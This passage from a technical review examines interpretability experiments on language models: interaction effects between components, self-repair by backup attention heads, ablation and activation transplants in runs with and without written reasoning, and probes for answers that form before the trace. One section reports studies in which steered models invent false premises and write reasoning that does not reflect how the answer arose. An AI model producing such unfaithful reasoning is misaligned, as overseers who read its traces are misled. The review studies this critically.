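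A harder case is indirect object identification (IOI). The model reads a sentence like "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to" and should continue with "Anna". The correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but only 0.509 when it used new names with none repeated. In GPT-2 medium, the next larger model, the correlation with new names was 0.15.

Tests on artificial networks can make the way components combine look simpler than it is in trained models. Some researchers test their methods on transformers that a program called Tracr compiles from hand-written code, so that they know the correct circuit. In 99 of 129 such networks, INT was practically zero for every component and pair of inputs tested. Unlike trained models, these networks keep each variable in its own part of the residual stream, which leaves components few opportunities to interact.

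A direct-answer prompt and a prompt followed by a long reasoning trace differ far more than two sentences with different names do. The bound therefore allows large interactions when an experimenter patches between the two prompts, but it is only an upper limit and doesn't show that such interactions occur.

Four heads from GPT-2 small show how much INT can matter. The effects are on the IOI margin, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one.

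| Head | What it does | PIE | INT | NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, head 9 | copies the right name to the output | 2.58 | −2.28 | 0.29 |
| Layer 9, head 6 | copies the right name to the output | 1.09 | −1.56 | −0.47 |
| Layer 5, head 5 | helps detect that a name occurs twice | 0.02 | 1.06 | 1.08 |
| Layer 10, head 7 | pushes towards the wrong name | −1.61 | 0.37 | −1.25 |

The first two heads are name movers, which attend to the right name and raise its logit. Restoring either one in a corrupted run helps a lot. In a clean run, removing head 9 does little harm, and removing head 6 even improves the margin on average. Layer 5, head 5 shows the reverse pattern. Restoring it alone does almost nothing, because its signal about the repeated name is useful only if later heads are also processing a sentence with a repeated name.

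### Interactions between several components

INT describes how a component interacts with the rest of the network as a whole. When an experimenter disables several components together, further terms appear. Let Y(∅) be the output of the intact model and Y(C) the output with every component in the set C disabled. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that

Y(∅) − Y(C) = sum of the single-component NIEs + sum of xINT over every group of two or more components in C

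For two components A and B, the cross-component term is

xINT(A, B) = Y(A) + Y(B) − Y(A, B) − Y(∅)

where Y(A) is the output with only A disabled. Its sign needs care. It is the negative of the two-by-two contrast I, which is Y(∅) − Y(A) − Y(B) + Y(A, B). When two components can stand in for each other, I is negative and xINT is positive. INT, by contrast, has the same sign as I. A reader of *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* therefore meets redundancy as a negative number when it concerns one component and the rest of the network, and as a positive number when it concerns a pair.

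In the Greater-Than task, for example, GPT-2 small reads a sentence about an event that lasted from a year such as 1732 to 17-something, and should prefer endings above 32. The outcome is the average logit of the later years minus the average logit of the rest. Disabling the MLP in layer 1 lowers this difference by 0.374, and disabling the MLP in layer 2 lowers it by 0.517. If the two effects were additive, disabling both MLPs would lower it by 0.891. The actual drop is 1.107, so xINT is 0.216 and I is −0.216. Disabling the layer 1 MLP therefore lowers the difference by 0.374 when the layer 2 MLP is intact, but by 0.590 when the layer 2 MLP is already disabled.

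Other pairs in the same circuit interact in the opposite direction. The MLP in layer 0 supplies input to later MLPs, so disabling it already removes part of what they contribute. Its xINT with the MLP in layer 1 is −0.286. One small circuit can contain both overlap and dependence, and a total effect near the sum of the single effects could hide both.

The most surprising interaction is between whole groups of heads. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and 26 of them make up the known IOI circuit. Disabling those 26 lowers the margin by 4.75, but disabling all 144 lowers it by only 3.68. Disabling the other 118 heads lowers the margin by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is already disabled, because those heads then push towards the wrong name. This reversal is a crossover interaction in the average margins.

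A set of 26 heads contains about 67 million groups of two or more, each with its own interaction term. Experimenters can't measure them all, so they have to decide in advance which groups to disable together.

### Self-repair

Self-repair is the best-documented reason components fail to add. The IOI circuit has three main name mover heads and eight backup heads, which the researchers who first mapped the circuit found by disabling the main three. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) set the outputs of these heads to zero, singly and together, and measured the effect. With no heads disabled, the margin was 2.57.

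| Heads disabled | Sum of the losses from disabling each alone | Loss from disabling them together |
|---|---|---|
| three main name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| eight backup heads | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| all eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing either group of heads alone has little effect, but removing both has 1.9 times the combined effect of removing each separately. Gong and colleagues found that the effects were roughly additive for a random set of heads of the same size, so the excess reflects the specific function these heads share.

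They also measured each group's direct contribution to the output. In the intact model, the three main heads contributed 2.52 to the margin. After those heads were removed, the backup heads' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68, and the margin fell only to 2.29. The backup heads account for only part of this repair. The combined contribution of the other 133 heads rose from −0.77, which counted against the right answer, to +0.39, a slightly larger change than in the backup heads.

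To test whether the backup heads' increased contributions helped preserve the answer, Gong and colleagues disabled the main heads again while holding the backups at their outputs from the intact model. The margin dropped by 0.57 more than when the backups could respond. Self-repair can also come from normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before each component uses it, so removing a large contribution makes the remaining ones relatively bigger. When the team fixed the scaling at its original values, the backup heads kept about 80% of the growth in their effects.

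Gong and colleagues show with a small equation why tests on the intact model can miss a backup altogether. Let q be 1 when the main component is present and 0 when it is absent, and let b be the backup's activation, 1 when it is active and 0 when disabled. Suppose that the support for the right answer is

q + (1 − q) × b

When the main component is present, the support equals 1 for any value of b. Disabling the backup then changes nothing, and the gradient with respect to b is zero, so the backup looks exactly like an irrelevant component. When the main component is removed, the support equals b and so depends entirely on the backup.

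Their method, conditional co-ablation, measures each candidate head's effect twice, with the main heads present and with them disabled, and ranks the candidates by how much the effect grows. In the IOI circuit, a randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best of the standard attribution scores, which estimate each head's importance in the intact model, reached 67%. Ranking heads by how strongly the size of their output correlates with that of the main heads, also in the intact model, reached 93%. However, disabling the top eight heads from that ranking along with the main ones reproduced the effect of losing the known backups less closely than conditional co-ablation did. When Gong and colleagues disabled three other heads that did similar damage instead of the main ones, conditional co-ablation's score fell to about 40%, so the method detects the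 loss of the main heads specifically and not just any disturbance.

The growth score works less well outside the IOI circuit. Across four kinds of circuit component in GPT-2 small, it agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. Even in the IOI circuit, the eight heads with the highest growth scores included only four of the eight known backup heads.

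The kind of ablation also affects which heads appear to be backups. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues replaced the main heads' outputs with activations from a corrupted prompt instead of zeros, three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers hardly responded. The largest response came from a backup head that harms the answer in the intact model, whose effect on the margin went from −0.36 to +0.24. Neither method is a neutral way to remove a head, because a head may never output zeros in normal use and an activation from another prompt can carry information of its own.

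### Interactions between the words of a question

Some interactions are the computation that a task requires. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on prompts about equal periods of time. If a conference runs from January to March, and an equal period begins in May, the correct answer is that it ends in July. The answer depends on all three months because the model has to add the gap between the first two to the third.

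They ran every combination of three months, A, B and C, and recorded the internal state at the final token after each layer. Then they split each state into parts by a method from statistics called analysis of variance, or ANOVA:

state = mean + (A) + (B) + (C) + (AB) + (BC) + (CA) + (ABC)

The part (A) is the average state over all prompts with that first month, minus the overall mean. The part (AB) is the average over all prompts with those first two months, minus the overall mean and the parts (A) and (B). The part (ABC) is whatever remains of the state. The parts add up exactly to the original state, so the split assumes nothing about how the network works. It describes interactions between input words, not between components, but it shows at which depth the network combines the words.

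Removing (AB) from the state lowered accuracy most at layers 15 to 17. From about layer 18, the three-way part mattered more, and removing it lowered accuracy sharply. Removing (AB) at layer 15 also prevented the three-way part from forming later, so the steps come in series. Arora and colleagues also changed the gap directly. When they shifted the state along the direction for the gap, in the layers where (AB) matters, the answer moved by the corresponding number of months.

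The parts (BC) and (CA) were just as neatly organised by the differences between their months, but removing either had almost no effect. Finding structure in an activation, like decoding information from it with a probe, doesn't show that the network uses what was found.

When Arora and colleagues kept only the mean and the three-way part of the state in the later layers, the model did better than normal. They suggest that the discarded parts may interfere with the answer in the last few layers. The comparison slightly favors the three-way part, because isolating it requires averages over all combinations of months, which the model doesn't have during an ordinary run. Still, the part of the state that carries the answer can't be written as a sum of contributions from individual months or pairs of months.

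### Why scores for single components mislead

What components write to the residual stream at a given moment adds exactly. Their effects often add approximately when the components are unrelated or the change is small, but tend not to when the components share a task, as the name movers and their backups do. Researchers select these task-sharing components for their experiments.

Choosing heads by a single score makes the problem worse. Layer 9, head 6 is one of the three main name movers in GPT-2 small. It ranks second among the 144 heads by PIE but 142nd by NIE. A researcher who corrupts one head at a time in clean runs would conclude that the head harms the model. But switching to PIE pushes eight of the nine heads that help detect the repeated name out of the top 26. Both rankings are accurate, but they measure the heads in different states of the network.

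Writing out reasoning also changes the state of the network. Suppose disabling a head leaves direct answers as accurate as before but lowers accuracy when the model writes a reasoning trace. The head may contribute more during written reasoning. Or it may contribute the same amount in both modes, but a backup compensates for its loss in direct answers and fails to do so at some point in the trace. To distinguish these explanations, the experimenter has to disable the head and its likely backups together in both modes.

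## Disabling and transplanting components in runs with and without written reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning, it may use the same components as it does for a direct answer, different ones, or the same ones more heavily. Researchers have studied this by disabling components in both modes and by copying activations from a reasoning run into a direct-answer run. Their results suggest that both modes use largely the same components, and that the model uses them repeatedly as the written reasoning gets longer. None of these experiments establishes that a component contributes more per use when the model writes out its reasoning.

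*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (Dura, Öztürk and Tekir, 2026) comes closest to a full two-by-two test. It studies Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small Alibaba model with 336 attention heads, 14 in each of its 24 layers. It uses 32 problems from SVAMP, a collection of short arithmetic word problems. In one, the model has to work out how many 4-square-foot tiles would cover the floor of a room 2 feet long and 12 feet wide.

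### Copying head outputs into a direct answer

Each prompt began with one solved problem, which included the working for reasoning runs and only the result for direct-answer runs. Both examples put the result after the words "The answer is", so that the experimenters could compare the two runs at the same point, just before the number.

Dura and colleagues took one attention head's output at one token of the trace and substituted it for that head's output at this point in the direct-answer run. They repeated this for every head and every token, each time measuring how much closer the direct run came to the reasoning run. One measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares the two runs' next-token probabilities and ranges from 0 when they are identical to 0.693 when they do not overlap. The other is the usual recovery ratio for activation patching, calculated from the margin, which is the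 correct token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token.

No single head made much difference, so they transplanted several at once. They grouped the tokens of each trace by part of speech (nouns, verbs, numbers and so on) to average out token-level noise. For each group they took the three heads whose transplants had worked best, then merged the lists and copied all of these heads together, about 12 per problem. The average divergence fell from 0.387 to 0.242, and the average recovery was 0.178, so the transplant closed less than a fifth of the gap in margin. The effect varied a lot between problems. In one about nails and planks, the probability of the answer token rose from 28% to 92%, but in one of the subtraction problems it fell from 24% to 2.5%.

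Dura and colleagues attribute the difference between single and joint transplants to coordinated interaction among the heads, but the difference alone doesn't show that. Twelve heads that each close 1.5% of the gap would close 18% together if their effects just added up. To show an interaction, they would have had to compare the joint effect with the sum of the single effects.

Two controls help narrow down what the transplant carries. When the activations came from a trace about a different problem, recovery was 0.096, a little over half of the original figure, so a good part of the effect doesn't depend on the problem's names and numbers. When the activations were random noise, recovery was −0.003 and the divergence was slightly worse than with no transplant, so simply disturbing these heads is not enough to produce the effect.

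Noise is a weak control because it doesn't resemble the activations the network normally produces. A better control would copy real activations from a direct-answer run on another problem. The two prompts also contain different solved examples, so the transplant may carry information about the example as well as about the reasoning. Both measures cover only the first token of the answer, which for 120 is just the "1", because Qwen2.5 writes numbers one digit at a time.

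### The same heads disabled in both modes

A transplant can show that an activation is enough to shift an answer, but not that the model needs it. To test whether the model needs the chosen heads, Dura and colleagues set those heads' outputs to zero and counted correct answers with a trace, with a direct answer, and with a bare equation such as 14 + 312 =. They repeated the test with heads chosen in other ways, including heads that had responded most favourably to noise. The last column adds the interaction I between the trace and the heads, in percentage points.

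| Heads disabled | Equation | Direct | Trace | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 31.3% | 65.6% | |
| Chosen by divergence | 9.4% | 12.5% | 0% | +46.9 |
| Chosen by margin | 9.4% | 9.4% | 6.3% | +37.5 |
| Chosen with another problem's trace, by divergence | 6.3% | 6.3% | 9.4% | +31.3 |
| Chosen with another problem's trace, by margin | 18.8% | 12.5% | 6.3% | +40.6 |
| Chosen with noise, by divergence | 18.8% | 6.3% | 12.5% | +28.1 |
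| Chosen with noise, by margin | 6.3% | 12.5% | 28.1% | +18.8 |
| Picked at random | 34.4% | 15.6% | 37.5% | +12.5 |

For the heads chosen by divergence, I = (65.63 − 0) − (31.25 − 12.50) = +46.9. For the same number of heads picked at random, I is +12.5. The difference of about 34 points estimates how much more the chosen heads matter to written reasoning than random heads do.

With 32 problems, each problem is worth about 3 percentage points. If we treat the cells of the table as independent samples, the 34-point difference has a standard error of about 12 points, which puts it nearly three standard errors from zero. This estimate is rough because the same problems appear in every cell and the usual formula gives a standard error of zero for a cell with 0% correct. The +12.5 for random heads has a standard error of about 16 points, so the true value could easily be zero.

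The positive sign of I doesn't depend on using percentages. Disabling the heads chosen by margin left 2 of 21 correct answers with a trace and 3 of 10 without one, so the proportional loss was also larger with a trace. In log-odds, I is about +1.9.

### How much of the interaction the design would produce anyway

If disabling a group of heads made the model get everything wrong in both modes, trace accuracy would fall by 65.6 points and direct accuracy by only 31.3, because direct accuracy starts lower. I would then be +34.4, even though the heads were equally indispensable in both modes. This floor effect accounts for most of the +46.9. Across the six groups of heads that Dura and colleagues selected by various methods, I averages +33.9, almost exactly the value expected if the model got everything wrong.

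The remaining 12.5 points for the first group come from four problems. With those heads off, the model still got these four right when it answered directly, but it got none right when it wrote a trace. If this difference is real, it is a crossover interaction, because writing out the reasoning would help the intact model and hurt the damaged one. But if the two modes were equally damaged, a gap of four to zero would still arise by chance about one time in nine.

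Disabling randomly picked heads partly addresses the floor problem, because it harmed direct answers about as much as disabling the chosen heads did (15.6% against 12.5%) and harmed traces far less. On the bare equations, however, disabling the random heads did no harm, while disabling the chosen heads reduced accuracy from 34.4% to 9.4%. The chosen heads are evidently more important to the model in general, and so few direct answers to word problems were correct to begin with that they may not show this difference.

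A bigger difficulty is that Dura and colleagues disabled heads at every token the model wrote in runs with a trace, so a small risk of error at each token could add up to a large loss over the whole trace.

The damaged traces fit this explanation. On the tile problem, the intact model calculated the area as 24 square feet, divided by 4 and answered 6. With the chosen heads disabled, it repeated "2 feet * 12 feet = 24 feet" and never reached an answer. On the problem about nails and planks, it mixed in the six friends from the solved example in the prompt. On a third problem, it wrote that 18 − 10 = 5. Only the last error is a failure of arithmetic. The direct-answer prompt already included the words "The answer is", so only a trace could fail by never reaching them. Some of the interaction therefore measures the model's ability to stay on the problem and reach an answer.

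Another concern is how Dura and colleagues selected the heads. They chose them separately for each problem and then disabled them on that same problem. They also chose heads that made a direct run resemble the reasoning run when transplanted, which favours heads that matter to the trace. The choice wasn't completely circular, because they selected on the effect of transplanting heads and tested the effect of disabling them. Still, a fair estimate would need heads chosen on one set of problems and disabled on another.

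The heads chosen with noise have no particular connection to reasoning, but disabling the ones chosen by divergence lowered trace accuracy to 12.5%, compared with 37.5% for heads picked at random. The selection procedure alone can therefore have a large effect. Dura and colleagues suggest that it finds heads that are sensitive to disturbance, which may also be true, to some degree, of the heads they chose with real traces.

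According to their pseudocode, they also selected the heads to disable in a different way for each mode. For direct answers, they used one set per problem. For traces, they used a set specific to each token, and they drew a new random set at each token for the comparison. A two-by-two test requires the trace and direct columns to describe the loss of exactly the same component, and these don't. This mismatch could make I larger or smaller.

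In the accuracy table, 10 of the 32 direct answers are correct, but in the problem-by-problem results nearly all of them are marked wrong. Dura and colleagues may have scored the two differently. If direct accuracy was really close to zero from the start, the interaction term, I, would reflect little besides the damage to the traces.

The evidence that the two modes share components holds up despite these objections. Dura and colleagues chose the heads for their role in traces, but disabling them also impaired plain arithmetic, with no word problem and no trace. The choice of heads was also fairly consistent. One head in layer 14 was among those chosen for 21 of the 32 problems, and about 70% of the choices fell in the middle third of the network. Dura and colleagues conclude that the heads aren't specific to written reasoning.

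### Transplanting features and whole states

A single attention head may have several functions, so some researchers transplant smaller or larger pieces of the network's activity. Chen and colleagues used sparse autoencoders for the feature transplants mentioned earlier. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The experimenter can replace some feature values with those from another run, convert the result back into an activation vector, and let the rest of the network continue from there.

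The experiment compared two of EleutherAI's Pythia models, with 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters. In the runs labelled chain-of-thought, the prompt contained three worked examples followed by a GSM8K problem. In the other runs, it contained only the problem. The activations came from layer 2 at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The experiment therefore tests how a prompt that invites reasoning changes the network's state, not how written reasoning changes it.

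In the larger model, copying just two features into the plain run raised the log-probability of the correct answer by more than 2.5 with one dictionary size and more than 3.2 with another. If these are natural logarithms, an increase of 2.5 makes the answer about twelve times as likely. In the smaller model, copying features brought no gain. With one dictionary size, copying more features steadily lowered the correct answer's log-probability, eventually by about 8. Chen and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought prompting creates useful internal features only in sufficiently large models, but they base this on only two models.

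Chen and colleagues had picked the features that differed most between the two runs, but features picked at random often worked better in the larger model. They take this as a sign that the useful information is spread over many features. The result could also come from how they trained their autoencoders. They trained a separate one for each kind of prompt, and separately trained autoencoders don't normally number their features in the same way. If they encoded each run with its own autoencoder, feature 17 in one run could be unrelated to feature 17 in the other, and picking the features with the largest difference would be little better than picking at random.

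The three examples also show the model what an answer looks like. A plain model that sees only a question might continue with almost anything, so part of the gain could come from showing it that it should produce a number. A prompt with three examples that give only the results would have separated this effect from that of the written reasoning.

The opposite transplant, from the plain run into the run with examples, had little effect in the larger model, at least with the smaller dictionary. In the terms used for activation patching, the pure indirect effect (PIE) is large and the natural indirect effect (NIE) is small, so the interaction between these features and the rest of the network is negative. We would expect this from redundancy. The model has 32 layers, and if its state at layer 2 loses what it took from the examples, later layers can still attend to the examples and recover it.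 The plain run has no examples, so the transplanted features are the only source of that information.

Mehrafarin and colleagues moved whole internal states from real traces into direct-answer runs. States from words such as verbs and names led to correct solutions more often than states from numbers and symbols. After a transplant from a word, the model was more likely to write out a correct chain of reasoning, whereas after one from a mathematical token, it tended to go almost straight to an answer, which was rarely right. The most useful states apparently didn't contain a finished result but steered the model toward a solution, which is closer to modulation than to passing on a number.

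*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a follow-up, turns this into a method for steering. The experimenters sorted the states of each trace by whether transplanting them led to a correct answer, then used the averages of the two groups to find a direction for each question. Before the model wrote anything, they rotated the last internal state of the direct-answer prompt once to point along that direction. This gave the correct answer on most of the questions that the model had got wrong both with and without a trace.

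These results are strong evidence that states from a trace can influence a direct answer, but they probably overstate how much knowledge the model contains. Someone has to know the correct answer to sort the states. Trying many transplants also makes a lucky success more likely. If each of 200 transplants had a 2% chance of succeeding by luck, at least one would succeed 98% of the time. But luck alone wouldn't explain why states from words do better than states from numbers.

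### Neurons that change when the prompt asks for reasoning

The clearest claim that written reasoning uses different components comes from research on errors. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) studied neurons whose activity predicts whether a model is about to give a wrong answer. They tested five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on six kinds of question, including law, science and computer code. For each model and kind of question, they trained a classifier on the activity of all MLP neurons, with a penalty that limited it to a few of them, the "hallucination neurons".

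Vaddi and Vaddi then repeated this with the model instructed to think step by step. The number of selected neurons often changed sharply. For general knowledge questions, it fell from 131 to 55 in one model and rose from 71 to 171 in another. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that written reasoning reorganises the signal across different groups of neurons. The classifiers worked about equally well in both modes, with an average score of 0.783 for direct answers and 0.806 with reasoning, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

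But the selection is unstable even when the prompt stays the same. When Vaddi and Vaddi retrained the classifiers with different random seeds, the number of neurons shared by two selected sets, divided by the number in at least one of them, averaged 0.467. For sets of equal size, this means about 64% of the neurons in one are also in the other. When several neurons carry similar information, the classifier may keep any one of them. A change between prompts is evidence of reorganisation only if it is clearly larger than the change between seeds, and a change in the number of selected neurons doesn't show that it is.

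The two prompts also lead to different mistakes, so the classifiers had different things to predict. For 6 of the 30 combinations, the results with and without reasoning were identical to three decimal places. Vaddi and Vaddi explain that the model gave identical answers in these cases and leave them out of their analysis, which is sensible because identical answers can't reveal a change in mechanism.

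These neurons don't appear to do much, which is the main reason not to rely on them. Vaddi and Vaddi multiplied their activations by factors from 0 to 3 in three of the models. Setting the activations to zero changed the rate of wrong answers by 0.2 percentage points, which is not statistically significant, and tripling them had a similarly small effect. On this evidence, the neurons are useful for predicting errors but not for causing or preventing them. The same components could therefore still produce the answer even when different neurons predict errors.

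### Heads that appear when a model learns to reason

Reasoning models get additional training on long reasoning traces, which might create new components for reasoning. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) tested this in *Thinking Sparks!* by comparing models' circuits before and after such training. They estimated how much each connection between components affects the output, kept those with the largest effects, and looked for attention heads that appeared only in the circuit after training.

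Fine-tuning on worked solutions added many attention heads to the circuit, and most of them stayed there for the rest of the training. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and gets a reward for correct answers, added fewer heads, and these came and went as the reward rose and fell.

A new head in the circuit may only set the tone of the answer's opening, rather than do reasoning. Park and colleagues found the circuits by contrasting the openings of the two models' answers. The reasoning model typically starts with something like "Okay, so I have this problem", while the original model goes straight into a solution.

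They tested the heads by disabling 5 to 10 of them at a time. The results below are for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on traces written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. AIME is a difficult mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, AMC is an easier one, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Heads disabled | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
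| None | 30.0% | 26.6% | 18.6% | 66.2% |
| New after reasoning training | 26.6% | 16.6% | 17.1% | 59.0% |
| Only in the original model's circuit | 30.0% | 23.3% | 12.1% | 53.0% |
| From a circuit for trivia questions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Disabling the new heads hurts performance somewhat more than disabling the old ones on AIME, and less on the other two tests. On AIME 2024, the model solved only one fewer problem without the new heads. In the 7-billion-parameter version, disabling them raised the AIME 2024 score from 40% to 53.3%. These results aren't convincing evidence that some heads are dedicated to reasoning.

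The results for the trivia heads call for caution in interpreting the experiment by Dura and colleagues. In the very small model, disabling these few heads reduced every score to zero, even though they have no special link to mathematics. Zero accuracy in a run with a trace therefore isn't evidence that the disabled heads were specific to reasoning. Disabling the trivia heads made little difference in the 7-billion-parameter model, which suggests that a very small model can be unusually fragile.

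### One model with its thinking switched on and off

Comparing two models mixes the effect of a reasoning trace with the effect of training. Park and colleagues avoided this by using Qwen3-8B, which can think at length before answering or skip the thinking, depending on the prompt. The circuits for the two modes largely overlapped. No heads belonged only to the thinking circuit, but the non-thinking circuit contained many additional heads. They suggest that the model compensates for the missing trace by using a broader and less efficient set of heads.

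*How to think step-by-step* (Dutta, Singh and colleagues, 2024), an older study of Llama-2 writing out its reasoning, also supports the idea of shared components. It found that much the same components were at work in different kinds of reasoning step, and that several pathways produced the answer in parallel.

When Park and colleagues disabled some of the additional heads in Qwen3-8B with thinking off, its scores rose on four of five tests. On AIME 2024, the score went from 30% to 36.6%, or two more problems. That was still far below the 80% the model reached with thinking on, so a surplus of heads explains little of the gap between the modes. With up to 64 attempts at each problem, though, the intact model solved slightly more problems at least once than the model without those heads, so the heads were of some use.

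With thinking switched off, the model can still work through the problem in its reply instead of answering directly. The comparison may therefore be between a long trace and a shorter one, in which case a large overlap between the circuits would be unsurprising.

Park and colleagues disabled heads only with thinking off, since they had found none that were exclusive to thinking. The two-by-two test has no result for disabled heads with thinking on, so we can't calculate the interaction term, I. Disabling the heads that the two modes share would have been more informative. Doing this in both modes could have shown whether the model depends on those heads more when it thinks, which we can't tell from the overlap between circuits.

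## Answers that exist before the reasoning is written

Disabling a component can show that a reasoning trace depends on it, but not when the answer forms. Given 204 + 443, a model might hold 647 in its internal state before it writes any steps. To look for such early answers, researchers train a probe to predict the model's final answer from its activations, either just before the trace or at points along it. If the probe succeeds early, they steer the model along the probe's direction and check whether the final answer changes.

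### Predicting the answer before the first step

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, did both with five models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. The developers had trained these models to follow instructions but not to reason at length. The models answered yes-or-no questions about whether a sentence contains an anachronism (such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima), whether a conclusion follows from some premises, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sports is plausible. Each prompt included four examples with written reasoning and ended with "Let's think step by step:".

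Cox and colleagues recorded the residual stream at that last colon, before the model had written anything. From 500 training questions per task, they computed

w = average state before a "yes" − average state before a "no"

where "yes" and "no" are the answers the model went on to give, right or wrong. For a new question, the probe's score was how closely the state pointed in the direction of w. They report the AUC, which is the chance that a random "yes" question scores higher than a random "no" question, so 0.5 is guessing. They also shuffled which option was A and which was B, so a probe could not succeed by predicting a letter.

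The table shows the range across the five models, except for the gain from the trace, which is an average. The last two columns come from edits to the trace, described below.

| Task | Probe AUC | Accuracy gained from the trace | Answers changed by an ellipsis | Answers changed by a wrong trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | +1.2 points | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | +9.7 points | 0–20% | 18–40% |
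| Social acceptability | 0.99–1.00 | −0.2 points | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 0.81–0.96 | +9.4 points | 10–52% | 16–54% |

The AUC was above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task, but in none of those with logical deduction. Cox and colleagues infer that the models work out logical deductions while writing the trace. The task averages fit this better than the results for individual models do. On logical deduction, Gemma 2 9B gained 24 points from the trace and had the highest AUC, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the lowest. Traces also helped almost as much on sports as on logical deduction, even though most probes did well on sports. This can happen because a trace that corrects one answer in ten leaves the other nine unchanged, so a probe can still predict most answers in advance.

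### Steering towards the other answer

To test whether w influences the answer, Cox and colleagues steered a model towards the wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly. They added α × w to the residual stream at every token the model generated, in the layer where the probe had worked best.

Any large disturbance can make a model answer at random, which on yes-or-no questions flips about half of the answers. To control for this, they also steered with random vectors at right angles to w and of the same length. The random vectors flipped up to about 50% of answers, but steering along w flipped more for every model and task. The difference was clearest in the two largest models, because random vectors affected them less.

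The steering was strong. Since w is the average difference between "yes" states and "no" states, α = 1 should be enough to turn a typical "no" state into a typical "yes" state. The experiment used α from 2 to 20, applied at every token. The flips are good evidence that the direction can change the answer, but they don't measure how much it contributes in an ordinary run.

When steering flipped an answer, the written reasoning tended to go wrong in one of two ways. Sometimes the model invented a premise that supported the wrong answer. One model, steered towards "plausible" on a sports question, wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases the premises were true but the conclusion did not follow. A model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit and that papayas cost more, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

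Cox and colleagues used a language model to judge a random sample of 200 traces with flipped answers. It labeled 47 as having only invented premises, 40 as having only a faulty conclusion, and 108 as having both. The combination became more common as the steering got stronger, so some of the traces with both faults probably reflect general damage to the steered model's reasoning.

Cox and colleagues answer two objections to their reading of the flips. The first is that steering simply breaks the model. They reply that random directions have a weaker effect, and that the invented premises often fit the new answer too well to come from a broken model. The second is that steering changes the content of the trace, which then determines the answer. They reply that a trace with true premises and a conclusion that doesn't follow from them can't have produced the new answer, so some influence must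 bypass the text.

The second reply has a weakness, which they acknowledge. They kept steering while the model wrote its final answer, so the added vector may have pushed the model directly towards "yes" or "no". We would expect such a push to produce conclusions that don't follow from the reasoning, even if the model's early answer had no influence. Switching the steering off just before the final answer would test this, but they leave that to future work.

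*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for choices between risky options. Steering only Qwen3-4B's reasoning shifted its choices in broadly the same way as steering everything it wrote, so much of the effect seems to have gone through the reasoning. If the same is true of yes-or-no questions, many of the flips are evidence that steering can change the reasoning, rather than that an early answer acts on its own.

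In an earlier blog post on this work, *Post-hoc reasoning in chain of thought*, Cox considers whether the model invents premises because steering corrupts the facts about Messi that it reasons from. The trace would then describe the model's reasoning accurately. Cox doubts this explanation, because making a false sports sentence plausible requires a specific falsehood, such as that the player plays the sport in the sentence, and the steered model produced suitable falsehoods for many sports. This is a good argument against random corruption, but a weaker one against the possibility that the vector represents something like "plausible" and makes matching words more likely at every token, without any early decision.

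Cox and colleagues come close to this view. They suggest that the probes detect general concepts such as plausibility, from which an observer can infer the answer, rather than a dedicated representation of "my answer is yes".

### How a trace can be unnecessary and still override

Cox and colleagues also edited the reasoning, using 50 correct responses for each model and task. In one test, they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis and had the model answer immediately. In the other, GPT-5 made small changes to the model's reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it.

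The ellipsis changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations. The wrong trace usually changed more, and on Anachronisms it changed over half of the answers in every model. For example, Qwen 2.5 3B was 78.8% accurate on Anachronisms with or without a trace. The ellipsis changed 10% of its answers, but the wrong trace changed 78%.

This pattern would arise if the model followed the trace whenever the trace implied an answer, and otherwise answered directly from the question. In an ordinary run, both routes would lead to the same answer, so deleting the trace would make no difference. If an experimenter made the routes conflict, the model would follow the trace. Deleting the trace shows whether the direct route is good enough by itself, but not which route supplied the answer when both were available. A low rate of changed answers after deletion is therefore poor evidence that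 the model had been ignoring its trace.

Using the ellipsis also differs from asking for a direct answer. On logical deduction, Qwen 2.5 3B was 83.2% accurate with a trace and 72.4% with a direct answer, so without a trace it should have missed at least 13% of the questions it got right with one. The ellipsis changed none of the 50 responses. On sports, Gemma 2 9B was 77.8% accurate with direct answers, yet the ellipsis changed 52% of its correct responses, about as many as guessing would. The examples in the ellipsis prompt, unlike those in the direct-answer prompt, still contained written reasoning. Cox and colleagues expected this to make the ellipsis version easier. It may have done so for Qwen, but the ellipsis seems to have made the task harder for Gemma.

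### Sub-answers that appear during the trace

Kudo and colleagues found little sign of early answers in multi-step arithmetic. A typical problem was A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?, and the model had to copy out the equations and solve them one at a time, writing B = 5 and eventually A = 6. They trained a separate probe for each variable at each token position and layer, and counted a value as available once a probe predicted it with more than 90% accuracy.

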